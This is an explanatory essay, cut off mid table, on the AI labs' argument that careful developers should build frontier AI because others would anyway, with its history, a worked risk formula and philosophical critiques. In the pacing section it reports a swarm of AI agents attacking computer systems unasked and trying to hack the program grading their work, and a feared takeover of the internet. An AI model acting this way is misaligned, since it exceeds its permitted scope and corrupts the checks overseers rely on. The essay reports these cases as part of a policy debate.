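# "If we don't build it, someone worse will": the AI labs' case for racing and its critics

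## What the argument says and where it came from

Several leading developers of artificial intelligence say that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have kept building since. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have defended this with versions of the argument that the technology is coming anyway, so careful developers should be among those who build it rather than leave it to less careful ones. This report calls that argument the racing justification.

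The danger they have in mind is mostly a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Time* magazine's essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) gives the simplest version of the worry, which is that systems far smarter than people could have goals that conflict with ours and the ability to pursue them on their own. The same writer had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers the summer before, and nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such systems at 10% or more. The worry is about the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A safety-focused lab is an AI company whose leaders say that reducing catastrophic risk is a main reason it exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as such a lab.

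### The premises

Anthropic's shortest statement of the argument appears in the document it publishes to describe the values it wants its models to have. There Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, admit that the company is in a "peculiar position", since it is developing a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

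1. Powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one careful lab does.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are, and the difference affects the chance of catastrophe.
3. A careful lab at the frontier lowers the total risk, compared with a frontier that lacks it.
4. So a careful lab should build.

The first premise is a claim about what would have happened had the lab not acted. How strong a claim it is depends largely on the word "regardless". It may mean that no single company can stop AI by abstaining, which is fairly modest, or that nobody, governments included, can stop or slow it by any means, which is much bolder. The modest reading is enough to make abstaining look futile, but it leaves open whether the lab would do more good by campaigning for a general halt. Askell and colleagues themselves write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more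 caution and less commercial pressure. So their argument is about the second-best course, and it weakens to the extent that the best one is achievable.

The second premise is easy to accept in general but hard to apply, because every developer can believe it of itself. The *Time* essay compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that a sprint might break the ice and drown everyone, but that Bob may be about to sprint and would be less careful, while Bob can reason the same way about them.

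Most of the dispute is over the third premise. It can be false even if the first two are true, because a careful lab that joins the race also adds a competitor.

### Three claims in one slogan

"If we don't build it, someone worse will" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The replacement claim is that if one lab didn't do the work, someone else would. That alone is no reason to build, because if an equally dangerous system would arrive on the same day either way, the lab's decision changes little except who earns the money. The claim works better as a defence against blame ("we added no harm"), and becomes a positive case for building only if the replacement would be worse. It is also weaker if a rival would have taken three years longer to reach the same point, since those years might have been used for safety research or passing laws.

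A separate argument is that useful safety work needs frontier models to work on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) rests much of the case for the company's existence on this claim, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly says that the company's best safety work has come from its most capable models. The claim could be true even if every developer were equally careful. It supports having a frontier model to study, but selling that model to millions of customers, or releasing a better one before a rival does, needs some further reason. Part of Anthropic's reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that commercial success pays for research on frontier models.

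They add that commercial success gives the company more sway over policy and industry norms. This is the influence claim, which holds that only leaders shape what rivals and lawmakers do. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values, so that developers have to compete over whose systems are safest. Chief executive Dario Amodei uses the phrase to mean raising rivals' safety standards by showing at the frontier that careful development is possible. This works only if the lab stays near the front and its rivals copy its safety practices as well as its products.

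Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others. A company that trained frontier models but never sold them would keep its research access, though it would lose revenue and probably much of its influence. A company whose rivals ignored its example couldn't claim to have influenced them, but it could still say that it had kept a worse developer out of first place.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

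The reasoning is older than either company's products. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange.

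By June Altman had a plan for a new group that would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it for the good of the world when the right use was not obvious. Altman also suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the project was under way, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needed. This was an early form of the influence claim, in which a lab builds first and then speaks about the rules as a builder. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

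OpenAI's founders objected more to Google's power than to its carelessness. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he said that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI. The second premise therefore began as a claim about who should control AI, and a lab can be right about that while being no better than its rivals at making AI safe.

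The emails also show that the new lab added to the competition from its first day. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook was spending. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to all of OpenAI's staff, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Three weeks later, someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its research away might increase the danger to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

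OpenAI turned the reasoning into a public commitment in its 2018 Charter, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

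The promise follows from the argument. If a lab is building because someone less careful would otherwise get there first, that reason no longer applies once someone equally careful is ahead, and a sincere lab should then be willing to stop competing. But OpenAI kept the right to judge who counted as value-aligned, and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

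Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the promise. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a promise to cooperate but not to yield. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may be right, but Altman neither mentions the clause nor revokes it. By 30 November 2026, the stated case for building had moved back towards the 2015 one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman base the case on human empowerment and list preventing concentrated power as one benefit of competition.

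Anthropic came out of OpenAI. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced in an *Organizational update* that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. The tone was friendly on both sides. In 2026 the journalist Kevin Roose gave a harsher account in *The Atlantic*, reporting that Amodei had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. According to Long Yue's retelling of that report in *一场改变AI格局的决裂* (2026), Amodei fought to protect the stop-and-assist clause during talks over a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, which was the likeliest way to honour the clause. In 2017 he had also objected to an internal idea of auctioning rights to future AGI among governments, because he thought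 it would worsen an arms race. OpenAI's spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company never considered selling AGI to any country.

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. It introduced itself publicly that May, with $124 million in funding, Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. The announcement, *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* (2021), does not mention less careful rivals. In it, Amodei described building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploying them for people's benefit, and expected to focus on research "in the immediate term". By January 2026, Askell and colleagues were describing commercial success as "central to our mission".

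So people have used the argument at least twice, the second time because they did not trust the lab that the first use had created. This does not refute the argument, since Altman may have been right about Google and Amodei about OpenAI, but each use added another well-funded competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the judgement that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

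### A worked example

The third premise is a claim about quantities, and writing it as one makes the disagreement easier to locate. Suppose that one future system will be decisive, so that the care taken by whoever builds it first largely settles whether there is a catastrophe. Let

- *q* be the chance that the careful lab builds that system first,
- *r_other* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it first,
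- *r_safe* be the risk if the careful lab does,
- *b* be how far the careful lab's influence cuts the risk from rivals, and
- *a* be the risk that its entry adds by making competition fiercer.

If the careful lab stays out, the risk is *r_other*. If it joins, the risk is *q* × *r_safe* + (1 − *q*)(*r_other* − *b*) + *a*. Subtracting the second from the first shows that joining lowers the risk if

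*q*(*r_other* − *r_safe*) + (1 − *q*)*b* > *a*.

In an invented example, the careful lab has a 30% chance of being first. The risk is 20% if a rival is first and 15% if the careful lab is, and the lab's influence lowers the rivals' risk by one percentage point. The lab's chance of winning then lowers the total risk by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points and its influence lowers it by 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points, for a gain of 2.2 points. If fiercer competition adds one point, total risk falls from 20% to 18.8% and the lab was right to join. If competition adds three points, total risk rises to 20.8%, and the lab has made the world more dangerous even though it is the most careful developer.

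| Invented case | *q* | *r_other* | *r_safe* | *b* | Joining helps only if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.3 | 20% | 15% | 1 point | 2.2 points |
| Lab is less safe than it thinks | 0.3 | 20% | 18% | 1 point | 1.3 points |
| Rivals ignore its example | 0.3 | 20% | 15% | 0 | 1.5 points |
| Both of these | 0.3 | 20% | 18% | 0 | 0.6 points |
| Lab is the favourite to win | 0.6 | 20% | 15% | 1 point | 3.4 points |

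In this sum, replacement is why staying out leaves the risk at *r_other* instead of zero, and *b* represents influence. Research access should lower *r_safe*, and also raise *b* if the lab publishes what it learns and rivals use it.

The quantities are not independent, so the last row does not show that a careful lab should simply try harder to win. A lab that raises *q* by moving faster probably raises *a* as well, because rivals respond, and may raise its own *r_safe* by leaving less time for testing. The *Time* essay lists considerations of this kind, including how much going slower improves safety and how much the danger grows when others speed up. Assuming a single decisive system also makes the case for joining look stronger than it is. If rivals can build something comparable a few months later, their systems can still cause the catastrophe, so coming first is worth less than the full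 difference between *r_other* and *r_safe*. The inequality also compares only joining and staying out. A lab could instead use its money and reputation to seek a general halt, which would be an attempt to lower *r_other* itself.

Even if every number were known, the formula would leave out any moral limit on imposing risk. In the starting case, a careful lab that wins still exposes everyone alive to a 15% chance of catastrophe, and almost none of them have agreed to it. The formula includes only the difference between 15% and 20%. Ordinary morality doesn't usually excuse an act because someone else would have done worse. A man who joins a robbery because the gang would otherwise have recruited someone more violent has still committed robbery, even if he was right about the other recruit. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic takes "full responsibility" for its actions whatever the competition,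 which at least rejects the excuse that rivals left it no choice.

Critics who press this point often accuse the labs of naive consequentialism, which means judging an act only by its foreseen results and neglecting bias, side effects and the value of firm rules. Consequentialists can share this complaint, because the people who estimate *q*, *r_safe* and *b* are usually the ones who want to found the lab. An error of a few points in their own favour is enough to make a harmful project look beneficial.

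## How the labs and their allies defend building at the frontier

### The research case of 2023

Anthropic gave its first full defence in March 2023, in *Core views on AI safety*. Anthropic said little there about less careful rivals. It argued mainly that safety research needs frontier models, so the world needs an institution that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety". It allowed that researchers might in principle learn enough from small, weak models, and gave four reasons for thinking that they can't:

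- Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Two examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides for a human judge.
- The worry is about future models, so researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow.
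- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to produce compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that to be possible only with large models.

In Anthropic's view, researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or alter its training need one developed in-house, because renting another company's model over the internet would not give them enough access. This claim turns a case for doing research into a case for founding a company, and it depends on how much access other developers will give outsiders.

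In 2023, Anthropic presented the belief that AI was coming anyway as a forecast. Several of its founders had worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with more data and computation. The company expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. But that growth depended on companies continuing to pay for it, and Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that did much to start the spending. The forecast was good evidence of what developers would do, but much weaker evidence that nobody could stop them.

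Anthropic admitted that its safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and wrote that it must make every effort to prevent this. But it also argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It responded partly by not publishing most of its capability research, the work that makes models better at tasks in general. It also delayed its first product, Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

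The delay shows that a lab can sometimes pass up an early launch. But the lab ended the delay because others had caught up, and a rule of that kind can only restrain a lab that isn't leading the public market. A leader that waits for publicly available models to catch up has to give up its lead. Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026.

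The 2023 defence also depended on how hard alignment would be, which Anthropic did not claim to know. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in power between countries. In its intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected to contribute most in this intermediate scenario, by finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading them.

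In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building them. If the problem were nearly insoluble, it might be right to halt AI progress while researchers worked on it.

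This is a more serious commitment than the slogan implies, since it includes a condition under which the whole project should stop. But that condition is hard to apply. Anthropic warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should act as if it might be in the worst case until it had enough evidence otherwise, but did not say how much evidence would be enough. The company would also have to decide whether to warn against the technology its income depends on.

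### The race to the top

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 states the replacement claim much more plainly, in the "calculated bet" passage. In an earlier version, which the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025, Anthropic insisted that its position "isn't cognitive dissonance" and referred readers to *Core views*. That document gives four reasons for studying large models but little explanation of why the world is safer with a careful lab in first place than with a careless one. Anthropic's main answer to that question is the race to the top.

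Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, begins his account of it by rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and that good choices can make it very small. If so, a company can do good by changing how the whole industry makes those choices. It would work roughly like this:

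1. The careful lab develops better safety methods and publishes them, so that rivals can adopt them.
2. Its responsible practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers and good press.
3. Rivals match the practices so as not to lose out.
4. The lab also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public and lawmakers to oversee everyone.
5. Total risk ends up lower than it would have been if the lab had never existed.

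Amodei's best example comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei calls the practice only "X", so readers can't check the claim. The pressure also presumably works best for practices that are easy for a rival to copy.

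Amodei also says explicitly that he isn't calling for a race to build safe AI before anyone else builds unsafe AI, which comes close to rejecting the slogan. He defends influence by example, which doesn't strictly require being first. He writes that the race to the top "works better" for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, and adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In the terms of the earlier inequality, taking the lead raises both *b*, the benefit of influence, and *a*, the danger from fiercer competition, and the theory doesn't determine which rises faster.

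In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) argues that rivals influenced by Anthropic race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent, moderately cautious engineering can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He is renewing the promise of 2023, again without stating a test for it.

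### Asking everyone to slow down

During 2026 Amodei came to think that careful building was not enough, given how fast the field was moving. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that four years earlier AI models could barely write one sensible line of code, and that they now wrote most of the code the big AI companies used.

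By September, Amodei was asking for the technology itself to slow down. One of his two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, which then help to build the next ones. He thought it had sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

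The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

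His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

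Amodei distinguishes this "pacing" from a pause. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would have to confirm that they had. He still thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI "made little sense", because the models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

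That is a good argument for slowing down now, but it weakens the defence Anthropic gave in 2023, which was that it had to build at the frontier because safety researchers lacked models worth studying. If they now have more than they can study, research access is a reason to keep today's models but little reason to hurry towards stronger ones. Giving evaluators employee-like access would also let at least some outsiders examine a lab's models and training. The case for continuing to advance therefore has to depend more on influence, AI's benefits, and who would lead otherwise.

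Amodei has become more specific on that last question. In September he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The worse developer in this version is a government such as China's, whereas OpenAI's founders had worried about Google. Losing job candidates can't be expected to draw such a rival into the race to the top, so Amodei relies on export controls and diplomacy instead. By Mowshowitz's account, he also argues that the democracies have enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, the threat from China gives labs a reason to stay ahead but doesn't justify skipping safety tests.

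The November essay turns the September plan into a five-part outline for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access. A speed limit would keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and another rule would regulate the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also says that companies that comply should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. These positions would not suit anyone who wanted only favorable rules. They also fit the racing justification, because a law that binds every American developer removes part of the reason to fear being overtaken.

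OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though from a different starting point. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, which fits the cooperation Altman had foreseen in *Our principles*. But OpenAI now defends building largely as a way to keep power spread out, and a pact among a few leading companies to limit their own speed might make AI safer while giving those companies more power. OpenAI therefore has its own reason to want governments as well as the labs to set the pace.

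Critics suspect a commercial motive. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that the call to slow down came from the leading company as it was preparing to go public. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to the industry are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell products, but much weaker evidence that they are right to build frontier AI, since a researcher can share the fear and conclude that nobody should build it.

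### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

Later that October, Alexander published the fullest defence from outside the labs, a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for a view he thought was gaining ground among people worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which says that any AI company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its employees should resign, including those who work on alignment and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that sees the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI even if others carry on. Alexander objects that the view has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

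His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, rather than a race. He thinks people should work for it but that it probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures where humanity survives, the pause failed and something else worked. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with most of the post, calls this its strongest point.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a critical reply by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out the steps of Plan C. Under this plan, the companies that take alignment seriously race now and widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system as safe as possible. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the other companies catch up. Halting capability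 work while ahead of rivals and using the time gained for alignment research is called burning the lead.

To see why the timing matters, suppose that two careful labs are each a year ahead of a careless one. If both keep going until they are close to building something dangerous and then stop, they have up to a year to work on the system they are worried about. If both stop today, the careless lab catches up in a year and then reaches that point with nobody ahead of it. Both plans use up the one-year lead, but the year is probably worth more for alignment research if it comes later, for the reason Amodei gives when he compares the models of 2023 to bacteria.

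In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, the economist Decker (2026) makes a similar argument about money. Safety measures such as closer monitoring or a delayed training run are expensive, he writes, and a company can afford them only if it has some market power and a lead over its competitors. He argues that if the leaders paused now, their competitors would catch up and all of them would take more risks. Decker is less worried than Alexander about the danger, and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

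Resignations damage the fallback differently. It needs companies full of people who take alignment seriously, because they would have to recognise the brink and insist on stopping there. If they all leave on principle, the company may keep its lead but no longer be willing to give it up. Alexander sees a wider conflict between the two plans. A global pause needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for verifying compliance, while the fallback needs people inside the labs who take alignment seriously. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks the traditional strategy of pursuing the pause while preparing for its failure was right, and that demanding unilateral stops sacrifices the fallback and may even make the pause less likely.

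How much is lost when a single company stops depends on who is left. In the invented example, if one careful lab stops today and the other continues, the second still has its full year and no longer has to negotiate a pause with an equally advanced partner, but everything now depends on that lab being as careful as people hoped. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest against all the careful developers stopping at once, or against a stop by the only careful developer. It also applies less to a temporary pause that ends if nobody follows, which Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses him of neglecting.

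The fallback is also hard to carry out, because companies that have competed for years must agree to stop when continuing would be most profitable, and must judge correctly when that moment has come. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. In a later reply to his critics, he says that this risk is still no reason to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender" (quoted and disputed in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He would like a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, for example, but wouldn't want a country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. Similarly, he thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

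Alexander says that none of his analogies is perfect. They do answer the charge that taking part in a bad contest is always hypocritical, since few people would call a Ukrainian soldier a hypocrite for fighting. But they fit AI less well in one respect that matters for the fallback, because winning the war would not itself threaten to destroy Ukraine, whereas a careful lab that wins the race still has to get alignment right in whatever time its lead gives it.

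## The charge that good ends are used to excuse dangerous means

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure it was under, but stresses that he did not call it fake. Coxon wrote that his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

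Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

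Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and took it just as seriously, but he stayed at the company and didn't say that Coxon was right to leave. They differ on whether the racing justification is a good enough reason to take part.

### Doing what someone else would have done

The best-known philosophical example of this excuse appears in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone's welfare.

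Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts a strain on the family that is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who would push the research along faster.

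If only results matter, George should obviously accept, since his family gains and the research slows down. Williams doubted that this was right, let alone obvious. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of lecture notes, explains his reason in terms of integrity. People have their own projects and commitments, as a father is committed to looking after his son and not just to the welfare of children in general. George's opposition to chemical warfare is one such commitment. A calculation that compares only how much research gets done leaves out the fact that George would be the one doing it.

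George's situation closely resembles that of a safety-focused lab, including the keener rival. If anything, George has the better excuse, because he would fill a job that already exists, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each added a new competitor. But his laboratory makes only weapons, while AI developers expect their work to do a great deal of good.

Utilitarians can also have their own reasons to think George should refuse. *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page on the case, has students consider whether "remote effects" could change the answer. One of these is the precedent effect, in which a person's act encourages others to do the same. This effect is probably tiny for a single chemist, but it may be large for AI labs, since Anthropic's founders used much the same reasoning about OpenAI that OpenAI's founders had used about Google.

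The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought most people are unlikely to take it very seriously once they consider real cases, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to rebut. He treated it as one of a family of arguments that a single person's act hardly matters.

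Glover's most famous example is about an act that seems too small to count. A hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reprints the passage, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the villagers go exactly as hungry as before. Glover's solution is a principle of divisibility, under which each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm even though no villager could detect that share.

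This is a good answer to an engineer who says that one person's work on a huge model changes nothing. It doesn't answer the claim that a rival would do the whole job anyway, because staying away would then not reduce the harm. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) also describes Glover's worry that if people generally accepted arguments of this type, they would use bad versions of them to rationalise terrible behaviour. One solution he discussed was to keep the idea "esoteric", so that only a few people knew of it. Anthropic has instead published its reasoning, which is more honest but lets any rival borrow it.

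Mowshowitz begins from the simpler idea that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He is not a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but racing to superintelligence strikes him as "rather deontologically evil".

A rule against building anything that might kill everyone needs a threshold, because some ordinary research carries a tiny chance of disaster. Hubinger's figure of 10% is far above any threshold most people would accept. A defender of the labs can reply that 10% is the risk from AI as a whole, and that a careful lab may add nothing to it or even reduce it. Mowshowitz is judging the danger of what a lab builds, rather than how much the lab changes the total risk, as the defender does.

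Someone who has had three drinks does wrong by driving friends home, but most people would be more forgiving if that was the only way to stop a friend who has had eight drinks from driving. A lab that builds frontier AI, however, doesn't stop its rivals from building it too. It can only hope to get there first or to set an example.

Alexander answers the moral charge by arguing that decent people often have to take part in contests they dislike. In the reply that Pace quotes, he calls American party politics evil but supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He thinks Twitter is terrible, yet he stays on it and doesn't ask honest people to quit, because bad people would then dominate the public square. He thinks any of these examples, or the ones about Ukraine and nuclear weapons, is more useful than repeatedly asking why people who oppose the doom machine are building it.

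Pace offers replacement examples in which the lesser evil creates the same danger as the greater one. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens also takes up arms, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, any country that fires more than 100 nuclear weapons will cause human extinction. One country races to build enough weapons to threaten extinction, and another races to make the same threat sooner. In both cases, Pace supposes that you have stopped the original villain and asks whether you would reward the imitator.

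He also imagines a social network so addictive that its users are dying, and a competitor that is just as deadly but plans to fix the problem once everyone has joined. In his last example, which is barely an analogy, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

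Pace's examples fit better in one respect than voting for a party or posting on Twitter, which don't produce a second copy of the thing people fear. But his Mexican and nuclear cases are too easy. Each has a government strong enough to stop the villain, and once it does, the imitator has no excuse. The labs say nobody is in that position with AI. If the Mexican government could not stop the cartels, some reasonable people would back the citizens' militia. In the social network case no one can step in, so whether the imitator is justified depends on how likely the promised repair is to work, which for AI depends on how hard alignment will be.

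### A rule that every side can adopt

Vitalik Buterin objects to the racing justification as a general policy. He appeals to the golden rule and to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which he reads as telling people to treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He summarizes Alexander's fallback plan as the claim that AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should get there first. Buterin thinks this is basically the same in practice as an openly nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur, though much gentler in tone.

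Buterin draws on an essay from the 2010s in which Alexander distinguished between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric because it works as well for bad people as for good people, while logical debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, it favours whoever is right. By this standard a lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, since it is as useful to a reckless company or a dictatorship as to a careful lab. Nothing about a race makes the most careful developer likely to win.

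Buterin also suspects that most serious conflicts are between sides that each have good grounds for believing themselves right. If so, someone who shows opponents no mercy because their own cause is just will usually be crushing another just cause. The labs' history of distrusting one another fits his worry fairly well, and the pattern could extend beyond American companies. A developer in China could read Amodei's essays, apply the same reasoning to China, and conclude that China must build the technology first.

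Alexander replies that he would prefer a mutual pause, then a pause among the most careful companies, with racing only as a fallback. This changes the rule that has to pass Kant's test to "pause if the others will, and race only if they won't". If everyone followed that rule, everyone might end up pausing.

Whether they would do so depends on trust. Suppose two labs must each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice, and each scores the results for itself as follows. The numbers are invented.

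| | Other lab pauses | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| This lab races | 2 | 1 |

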